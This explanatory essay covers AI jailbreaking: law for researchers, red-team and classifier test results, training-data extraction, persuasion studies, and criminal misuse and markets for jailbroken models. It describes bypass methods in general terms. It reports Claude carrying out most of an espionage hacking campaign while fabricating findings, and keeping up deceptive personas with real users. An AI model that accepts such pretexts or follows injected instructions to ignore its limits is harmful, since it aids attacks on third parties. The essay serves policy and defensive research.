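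The student has the most at stake when publishing. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawbreaking. Detailed instructions have less protection than advocacy. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The court relied heavily on the publisher's concession, made for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help murderers. A researcher who publishes to get a flaw fixed would not make that concession.

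A working jailbreak is a harder case than an essay about one because a reader can paste it into a chatbot and use it. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the program that broke DVD encryption. The court reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did, as opposed to what it expressed. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a prompt but would still need a law against distributing it, and for most jailbreaks it is difficult to name one. The student can reduce the risk by describing the method in general terms and leaving out the dangerous answers, which a paper about a guardrail's weakness seldom needs.

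The First Amendment restricts only the government, so OpenAI or Anthropic could still close the student's account over a paper that no court could suppress.

### Alien Chat

China has prosecuted people for AI text that would mostly be lawful between adults in the United States. In 2023, two developers whom the press calls Wang and Li built Alien Chat, a companion app that ran on a large language model from abroad. Police detained them in April 2024 after finding explicit content in the chat histories, by which time the app had 116,000 registered users and 24,000 paying ones, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). ComplexDiscovery put the membership fees at more than 3.63 million yuan, or about $520,000.

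In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two developers to prison for creating pornographic material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. The court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, of which 3,618, or 29%, contained what it called obscene material.

Prompts were central to the conviction. According to OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), the court found that the developers had intentionally modified the model's instructions and that this directly enabled it to produce the illegal content. In effect, the two developers had jailbroken someone else's model on behalf of all their customers. Although the jailbreak was not itself the crime, it helped to answer the obvious defense that the developers wrote neither the users' requests nor the model's replies.

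That defense was still unresolved in mid-April, when Cao (2026), in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, wrote that the case was still under appeal. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, had reported in January that the appeal court adjourned the case to wait for expert opinions on the technology. Those opinions could matter a good deal, because if the original model would have written much the same replies without the developers' instructions, the instructions caused less than the trial court thought.

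In a later, simpler Chinese case, a court in Zhejiang province sentenced six people who had modified an image and video model to bypass its safety controls and sold the results, according to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026). They had generated hundreds of thousands of obscene images. The defendants in both cases were running a business, so neither case shows much about how a Chinese court would treat a researcher who produced a few obscene replies and reported them.

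### What the student can test safely

The student's own project is safe under these American laws because the student does not intend to damage a computer. This holds in variants A, B and C, since the account and the key do not affect whether the text is legal. A stolen key might, however, make a jury less willing to believe that the student meant well.

The student can also make the project safer by using a harmless stand-in. Instead of asking the model to attack a real company's server, the student can write a small program with a deliberate flaw, put it on a computer with no internet connection, and ask the model to attack that. If the model complies, the guardrail has failed and nobody is at risk. With explosives, the student can stop as soon as the model starts to give details it should withhold, and keep the answer out of the paper.

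Stand-ins make test results less accurate. A developer may guard against the real output more heavily than the substitute, so a prompt that gets a model to write an attack on a toy program may fail when the request is for something worse. For most research, that loss of accuracy is acceptable.

A tester can check whether an image model will produce adult nudity and, separately, whether it will produce ordinary pictures of children, but the only direct way to learn whether it will produce sexual images of children is to commit the crime. The UK AI Security Institute calls the methods that companies use instead "indirect and imperfect". A developer can at least run its text filters with the image generator switched off, but an outsider with an ordinary account cannot.

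If the student suspects a weakness of this kind, they should report the indirect evidence to the developer without testing it further. American law requires AI services, like other online providers, to report apparent child pornography to a national clearinghouse, which passes reports to the police. The police might therefore contact a student who ran the test before the developer's safety team does.

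## What jailbreaking has shown about AI systems

Researchers who defend jailbreaking say it measures whether guardrails work, reveals harms that refusals hide, lets outsiders check what companies say about their products, and leads to fixes. There is good evidence for all four claims, but much of the best evidence comes from testers whom the companies invited, so it is weaker support for a student who tests without asking.

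### How long a guardrail holds

A developer can easily count how often its model refuses plainly worded requests for instructions for making nerve gas, but that count doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond to someone who spends a week trying to get an answer. The developer can find that out only by having someone try.

Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, published in January 2026, is one of the largest of this kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered bounties for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model with no safeguards, and a method that succeeded on more than five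 questions counted as a high-risk weakness. Anthropic ran this kind of test on four designs:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
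| Two-step design, with a cheap check before a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final design, which also examines the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. Testers found one weakness in the final design in 198,000 attempts. At the two-step design's rate, they would have found between one and two on average, so the result is about what Anthropic could have expected if the final design were no better. The comparison with the previous generation is more convincing, because at its rate testers would have found nearly four. Anthropic also changed the questions and bounties along the way, so none of these comparisons is exact.

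Bounty testers found no method that got the two-step design to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The zero for that design therefore depends partly on who was testing as well as on how strong the guardrail was, and the same could be true of the final design. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

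In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's guardrails against hacking. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious request the company had given them, including in longer tasks where the model acts over many steps. Those six hours are better compared with the 30 hours behind the one serious weakness in Anthropic's final design than with the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's testers spent in total, nearly all of them unsuccessfully. Even that comparison is imperfect, because hacking tools have many more legitimate users than nerve gas does, so a guardrail against hacking has to let more requests through.

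AISI did just as well against OpenAI's next models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours. The testers could immediately see the conversation-monitoring AI's reasoning and its verdict on each attempt, and they could read the exact wording of its policy. Criminals would not have this access, so they would probably need longer.

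These tests also measure how useful a jailbroken model is, which a simple count of successful jailbreaks does not show. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. By contrast, two attacks on Anthropic's previous classifiers made the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

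Guardrails seem to be getting stronger overall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that vulnerabilities remained, but that jailbreaking the best-protected models took longer and required more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request. It reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

There is less public evidence about the newest models. As of October 26, 2026, AISI's blog had no post about jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or any model released since September. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra was about unauthorized attacks the model carried out in simulations, not jailbreaks. OpenAI's own jailbreak figure for Astra covers only the model's refusals, not the classifiers behind it.

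For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 and the older Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attacks. It used 7,826 harmful requests to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts, and all three models resisted most of them. Five other AI models rechecked each apparent success, and the institute counted it only if at least four agreed. This was a sensible precaution, because an answer can look like a successful jailbreak but contain nothing harmful. However, automated attacks can't substitute for a week's work by AISI's experts.

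### What a refusal can hide

A model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. Developers know this in general but may not know which abilities or information their own model's refusals conceal.

The best example is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which tested how much memorized training text an outsider could recover from language models. Models sometimes memorize passages of this text, which can include private information. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and the rest were at universities.

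The researchers first collected 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the model behind ChatGPT, and only 0.02% were in passages copied from text they could find on the web. By this measure, ChatGPT seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They then found that a certain kind of repetitive request could make the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce web-like text, some of it memorized, which raised the rate of copying about 150-fold. For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages, confirmed by matching them against nine terabytes of public web data.

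The researchers examined 15,000 of the outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, belonging to dozens of real people.

They also showed why an ordinary test would have missed this. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had recited and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. OpenAI's training had made ChatGPT much less likely to recite the text but had not removed the text from the model.

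Unlike a typical jailbreak, this request did not ask for anything forbidden, but it got around the same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse. ChatGPT would have scored very well on a privacy test that relied on polite questions.

Tests for dangerous content have the same blind spot. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, researchers had AI models talk other AI models into giving harmful answers. For comparison, they also put the same requests to the target models directly, which produced almost nothing harmful. Even DeepSeek-V3, the worst by one measure, gave the most harmful kind of answer only 4.28% of the time. A developer who ran only the direct requests would have thought the models were largely safe.

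However, a jailbreak can also produce things that were not hidden in the model. If a user coaxes a chatbot into playing a villain and it writes something vile, this may show only that it can play a villain when instructed. Nasr and colleagues could prove their point because the text the model produced already existed elsewhere. A researcher who gets instructions for a weapon can't check them as easily and needs an expert to say whether they would work.

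### Persuading a chatbot

Some researchers jailbreak models to learn why the models behave as they do. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) studied whether persuasion tactics that work on people also work on models. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* made those tactics famous.

In one study, researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated drugs or ingredients. For each of seven tactics, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that did not, then ran each prompt 500 times for every model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied 35.3% of the time without the tactics and 51.3% with them, and all three were susceptible. The most effective tactic was getting the model to answer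 a milder question first, which raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%.

The control prompts make this evidence much more informative than a screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving. When a model answers a user who flatters it, it might have answered without the flattery, and here it often would have.

The researchers chose substances that the models refused to discuss only some of the time, so 35.3% is not the rate at which chatbots generally help people make drugs. The result for milder questions also has a simpler possible explanation than a humanlike wish to be consistent. A model that has just explained how to make one chemical has that explanation in its context as an example, and may continue the pattern.

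It is also unclear how much models have improved. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, the same tactics raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents the smaller effect in the new study as good news about newer models. But Meincke and colleagues note that the earlier study used a smaller model that did not reason before answering, and that it tested an easier request, to insult the user. Some of the apparent progress may come from the change in the test.

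This research is useful for understanding how models work, and hobbyists have long used similar tricks without measuring their effects. It may also conflict with company terms. Half of the conversations, or 63,000, used a persuasion tactic to get an answer that the model might otherwise have refused to give. If the companies had not given permission, a lawyer could describe the experiment as 63,000 attempts to get around their safeguards.

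### Checking what companies say

Customers and regulators mostly depend on AI companies to tell them how safe a model is. Outsiders can test those claims by jailbreaking the model. The training-data study tested ChatGPT's apparent privacy, and Reid Southen's pictures tested Midjourney's ability to avoid copying films, although he mostly did not need a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks are most useful for disproving broad claims. One working example refutes a company's claim that its model cannot give instructions for a certain attack, but companies rarely make such claims now. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. One example hardly contradicts that, but a record of how long several competent testers took to find one would test whether OpenAI has met its aim.

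The argument over Fable 5 in June shows how an outsider's evidence can fall short. Readers of SecurityWeek could not easily tell whether Pliny or Anthropic was right, because the two sides disagreed even about which model had written some of the answers. A tester who keeps full logs and has an expert review the answers can contradict a company much more credibly.

Even official testers can't always check that the product on sale is safe. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's guardrails, OpenAI made several changes, but the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final guardrails worked. OpenAI reported that they blocked every serious hacking jailbreak from its other outside tests. That may well be true, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes helped against AISI's jailbreak.

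### From a jailbreak to a fix

Nasr and his colleagues discovered their attack on July 11, 2023, and told OpenAI about it on August 30. They gave the company 90 days to deal with it before publishing, a common period in computer security, and thanked OpenAI for working with them. In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started to answer such requests with a warning that they might violate OpenAI's content policy or terms of use.

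This made the attack harder to repeat but did not remove the memorized text. It also made the test a possible violation, so a researcher who later wanted to check whether the problem was gone would have to ignore a warning.

Anthropic's response to its own testers was more thorough. They had beaten its previous classifiers mainly by scattering a harmful request through harmless material and by getting the model to disguise its answers. Anthropic then had one classifier read the question and answer together, and the rate of serious weaknesses fell by more than half. This is a much better fix than blocking particular prompts because it addresses why those prompts worked.

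Government testers contributed to this kind of improvement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found universal jailbreaks that used similar disguises, which led Anthropic to make targeted changes to its filters. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart.) The testers also built a system that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

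OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 falls between these cases. The best jailbreak from its automated search initially succeeded on 10% of the CyberGym tasks with the guardrails on, and on none after OpenAI made changes. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported. But AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones, which suggests the underlying weakness remained.

Fixes can also block legitimate work. The hacking guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI admits that they get in the way of some legitimate users. If a developer responds to every jailbreak by making its model refuse more requests, the model will also refuse legitimate requests from people such as penetration testers and chemistry teachers. The best fixes help the model recognize harmful requests more accurately, as Anthropic's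 seems to have done. Anthropic's final design refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation.

### Did the testers need to break the rules?

Most of this evidence is a weak argument for unauthorized jailbreaking because the testers succeeded without breaking any terms. Anthropic's testers worked under its own program. AISI had the companies' cooperation, as did the four private organizations that tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month.

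Permission also improved the outside testers' work, because OpenAI gave them special access to the model and told them immediately which attempts its classifiers had flagged, so they could look for weak points systematically. The student in variant A sees only a refusal and may not know whether it came from the model or a classifier. If the aim is to find the most dangerous weaknesses in the strongest guardrails, ten experts with this access are probably more useful than a thousand customers without it.

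The training-data study is the best evidence on the other side. The researchers told OpenAI about their attack seven weeks after they found it, and there is no sign that OpenAI had asked them to look. Other uninvited users had independently noticed the same odd behavior in early August 2023, before the researchers reported it, though they did not realize that the model was reproducing its training data.

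But the same study also supports testing by the company itself. Nasr and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to assess a chatbot's privacy without access to the original model it was made from. OpenAI had that model and could have found the flaw with a much simpler test, though the public learned of it from these outside researchers. They suspected that OpenAI had done some privacy testing before release. If so, it either missed the problem or did not consider it serious enough to delay the product.

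The strongest reply to the objection concerns who gets permission and for what. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a paper whose 34 authors included experts in machine learning, law and security. They wanted AI companies to do more for independent researchers, including protecting them and giving them a proper way to report flaws. In a talk also titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) praised the companies' own teams but argued that they could not cover everything because these systems have too many possible flaws and too many users around the world. For example, a San Francisco team that tests for bioweapons very well may never check how a model responds to a patient who describes symptoms in Yoruba.

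A company that chooses its outside testers can also exclude them. AISI had worked on Anthropic's guardrails since at least 2025, with access to early versions and internal security information. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of the testing before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI could still test the model later, but its findings would come too late to change the guardrails before launch. A doctoral student has little reason to expect better treatment than a government institute with some of the best jailbreakers in the world.

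Research done with a company's permission also tends to cover a narrower range of subjects. Anthropic's eight questions were all about weapons, and AISI's test of GPT-5.5 used malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. These priorities are sensible for preventing catastrophes, but they leave out most of what a critic might want to examine, such as discrimination, copied artwork or bad advice to teenagers. A company has less reason to invite a study that could become evidence in a lawsuit against it.

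Companies can also limit what approved testers publish, but the testers' findings still sometimes become public. AISI announced a method for breaking the best defenses while it was working closely with the companies that built them, and OpenAI published AISI's embarrassing results in its own reports.

According to Anthropic's footnote about the two-step design, experts outside the bounty program beat it. They may still have had permission, since Anthropic thanks AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions of its system. Their success shows that one group of testers can miss what another finds, even when the first group makes more than half a million attempts. This is a good argument for letting more people test, which companies could do by approving more testers.

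The evidence therefore supports independent testing more strongly than it supports rule-breaking. Invited experts are better at measuring the guardrails that companies already worry about, while uninvited researchers are more useful for finding problems that a company has not thought of or would prefer not to study. If companies readily approved research into those problems, researchers would have little reason to do it without permission. Companies often don't, and some of this research would probably never happen if everyone waited to be asked.

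By this standard, the student's project is not an especially strong case for breaking the rules. Attacks on software are among the first things OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to test. The student might still find something the professionals missed, but a student who studied a neglected kind of harm could more plausibly claim that nobody else would do the work.

### What one more jailbreak teaches

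Serious researchers and developers no longer claim that a language model is impossible to jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic". Showing in December 2026 that a new chatbot can be tricked therefore confirms what its developer already says.

A new jailbreak can still be useful if it answers an open question. It might reveal a kind of harm that nobody had tested for, as the training-data attack did. It might defeat a defense that had previously held, or leave all of a model's abilities intact when earlier attacks had damaged them. A familiar trick can also be informative if it works on a product whose developer said it had fixed the problem. Researchers learn very little from another variation on a known role-playing prompt, even if it gets a shocking answer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is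 partly meant to distinguish such cases.

People who jailbreak models for fun tend to post the prompt that worked and leave out the many that failed. This makes guardrails look weaker than they are and hides improvement from one model to the next. If a working prompt took twenty minutes to find last year and a similar one takes three days now, the guardrail has improved a great deal, but screenshots of the two successful jailbreaks look the same.

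The student could therefore make the paper much more valuable without finding another jailbreak. It should report how many attempts failed, how long the successful prompt took to find, and how often it works when repeated. An expert should check whether the answers are correct and whether the jailbreak made the model less capable. The student could also ask the same questions without the jailbreak, as the Wharton team did, because the model might have answered some of them anyway. Once the developer has changed its guardrails, the most useful test would be to retry the prompt and some close variations, to see whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the wording. The student would need a working account for that, which the developer may have closed by then.

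## What jailbreaks have been used for

A developer that gives the student a working account to retest a jailbreak takes a risk in the hope that the test will do more good than harm. There are serious reasons not to take that risk. Criminals also pose as researchers, and a jailbreak produces the material that guardrails exist to prevent. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, people who could never have found it themselves can use it too.

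There is evidence for each of these claims, but it is harder to show how much harm jailbreaks have caused. That depends on what each jailbreak added, and an attacker who gets past a model's refusals often had other ways to do the same thing.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into organizations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

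Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing, and they split the work into small tasks that looked routine. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

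Claude also made the attackers' work harder because they had to check its results. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

The jailbreak mainly let the group use the model in place of additional workers. The group's tools were mostly free programs that professional testers use, and a government could have hired more people to run them. Without the jailbreak, the group would have needed those people or a less capable model. The jailbreak therefore probably made the campaign larger and faster, even if the hackers could have managed any single break-in without it.

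The lie worked only until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations.

### Attackers who say they have permission

This kind of lie seems to be common. For *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the security research group Cisco Talos collected records of prompts that attackers had left on computers. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most attackers simply said they had permission for what they were asking, and the models usually accepted this without proof.

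In one case, a man running a bulk email operation asked a model whether his plan was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his site and called the messages close to phishing. When he replied that the recipients were former users, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

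Talos could only study attackers careless enough to leave records, so more careful ones may use better methods. But its findings give companies a good reason to ignore claims of permission that users make in a chat.

Reporting a flaw is evidence of good faith, but not proof. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker, apparently linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies. The hacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

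Getting past a model's refusals does not give an attacker technical skill. Talos followed a person with little programming knowledge who got a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs to use in such attacks. The model started to object when the purpose became obvious, but only after it had supplied the basic tools, which the attacker then struggled to fix or improve without its help. Skilled attackers got much more from the same models, which suggests that published jailbreaks help skilled attackers most, even though they need the help least.

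Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organize AI agents, and no longer for their technical skill. This partly contradicts Talos, but by either analysis an attacker needs much more than one answer that the model should have refused to give.

### When Claude refused and the user got around it

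Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the users met refusals and got some of what they wanted anyway:

| User | What Claude refused | What the user still got | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran | The user built and tested the tools with Claude but did not run attacks through it |
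| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Many requests | Guidance software for a rocket | A test firing that appears to have failed |
| Police academy student in China | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance that named ten private citizens to "control" | Unknown |
| Istanbul company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a defamatory dossier | Reworded material that served the same purpose | No sign that the content spread among real users |

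The Yemeni case is the most alarming because it involved a physical weapon. The engineers already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and Claude took the place of the programmers they would otherwise have needed. When a test failed, they asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them, but they had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

Anthropic documented no theft or injury resulting from any of these four jailbreaks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company usually can't see what people do with Claude's output.

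Other users in the same report did a great deal of damage with little or no jailbreaking, so making jailbreaks impossible might not prevent this kind of misuse. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled, including some where it had noted the harm in its reasoning.

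Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed reports and can see only its own customers, so the evidence does not show that criminals prefer Claude.

### The trade in jailbroken access

People who can't jailbreak a model can pay someone else to do it. In February 2025, a user called keanu on the crime site BreachForums offered a tool that was really Grok with instructions to ignore its guardrails, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

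Kriminal.ai, which the security company ThreatDown exposed in August 2026, sold subscriptions to jailbroken AI models. It operated on the open web and charged between $12.99 and $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* showed from the site's code that Kriminal sent most requests to Grok and some to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, adding text to each one that told the model to ignore its limits. Kriminal did this despite advertising itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". It also offered Claude for long documents, although the code did not show how it got access.

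The jailbreak was most of what Kriminal had to sell, so it contributed more here than in the espionage campaign. Customers needed no skill and no account with xAI. But they may not have done much with the service. Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages each. ThreatDown did not identify any crime committed with it.

A business like this is also fragile in that it depends on companies that forbid what it does. xAI could cut off Kriminal's main model by closing an account. ThreatDown is less hopeful, pointing out that each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. Kriminal could also presumably open another account.

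In March 2026, the trader who became known that July, a person calling himself Trim, posted a free guide on a Russian-language crime forum to getting past the safety limits of Claude Opus. Another user replied to confirm that the methods worked. (*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the post to March 13, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives March 31.) On June 21, Trim returned with a product, built on those methods, that scanned websites for weaknesses and wrote up the results. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

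This is good evidence that published jailbreaks spread, and that someone can package one for less skilled users within three months. It is weaker evidence of harm, because neither account names a victim. Much of Trim's product also consisted of 14 conventional scanning tools. Claude Opus 4.8 examined the most serious findings, and GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote reports.

Maor was especially worried that Trim had adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, and described that prompt as the main source of rules on what the model must never do. This seems exaggerated, because Anthropic itself publishes the prompt and relies on other guardrails to stop dangerous output. Trim's product also did not run on Fable 5.

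Trim said he had paid $4 for a gray-market key to Claude. The trade in keys is separate from the trade in jailbreaks, though criminals often want both, as the Storm-2139 group allegedly did. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks with AI use billed entirely to stolen keys. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

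Buyers in this market can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly supplied a different model, and its software stole customers' Anthropic account passwords.

Some sellers have stopped relying on jailbreaks, which are unnecessary if a model never refuses. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reported that the security company Sophos had found a subscription service called Luciferus that could write malware.

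### What attackers can get without a jailbreak

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, so a jailbreak of a commercial model matters only if that model offers something better. The jailbreak's capability gain is what it lets a user do that other available tools would not.

The advantage of closed models over open-weight ones for hacking is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of October 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

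These models rarely refused testers' requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, so the testers repeated them.

AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did not get as far.

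On one test, the gap has disappeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym hacking tasks, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's jailbroken GPT-5.6. Different companies produced these scores, so the small difference means little. But an attacker who wanted to find the kinds of flaws that CyberGym covers would gain almost nothing by jailbreaking GPT-5.6. (In August, GLM-5.3's developer was giving access only to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI was counting it as an open-weight model.)

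Attackers know about these alternatives. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. Trim's guide recommended other models for requests that Claude would not answer, including a version of GLM-5 that did not refuse requests and that readers could run on a rented server for $3 an hour. Anthropic also found a platform that used more permissive models to handle requests Claude would refuse. The platform served dozens of life scientists, some connected to military institutions. Claude had written much of the routing code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

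This comparison greatly weakens the case against jailbreaking an older model to get a phishing email or simple malware, but does much less to weaken the case against jailbreaking the strongest models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the best closed American models, and AISI warned that its estimate did not show how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

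Six months is also a long time in computer security. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before everyone has the same abilities without the same safeguards. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them, and Epoch AI showed in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A public jailbreak of a much stronger closed model would give attackers abilities like these months earlier.

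The date of an attack matters for the same reason. GLM-5.3's ability to do similar work now doesn't excuse the 2025 espionage campaign, because the hackers couldn't have used that model then.

These figures do not apply to biology either, because AISI and Epoch AI measured hacking. One of Anthropic's cases suggests that guardrails can make a real difference in biology. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest, which helped mostly with routine analysis and planning. A jailbreak of a stronger model might have given the researcher much more help.

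An attacker who uses a commercial model leaves evidence with the company that runs it, which is how Anthropic discovered the spies and the rocket engineers. Developers can't see how their downloaded models are used. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and there was no account for an AI company to close. Strong guardrails may therefore push some attackers toward models that nobody monitors. This is a drawback of guardrails, but hardly a reason to let people jailbreak the most capable models.

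### Sexual fiction and other legal requests

Many people jailbreak chatbots to get an explicit love scene, a violent story or a crude joke that the developer has chosen not to allow, rather than to attack anyone. Such requests probably make up most jailbreaks, but there is little public data to confirm this.

Few of the available figures measure what jailbreaks have been used for. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 67.3% had used AI to make malware or other tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because Anthropic had banned all of these accounts for hacking-related misuse, the sample excludes people who wanted other things, such as love scenes.

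Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of Grok, cites an average of nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images. This shows large demand for sexual material, but many of those users probably didn't need a jailbreak. The figure also combines harmless requests with attempts to digitally undress real people.

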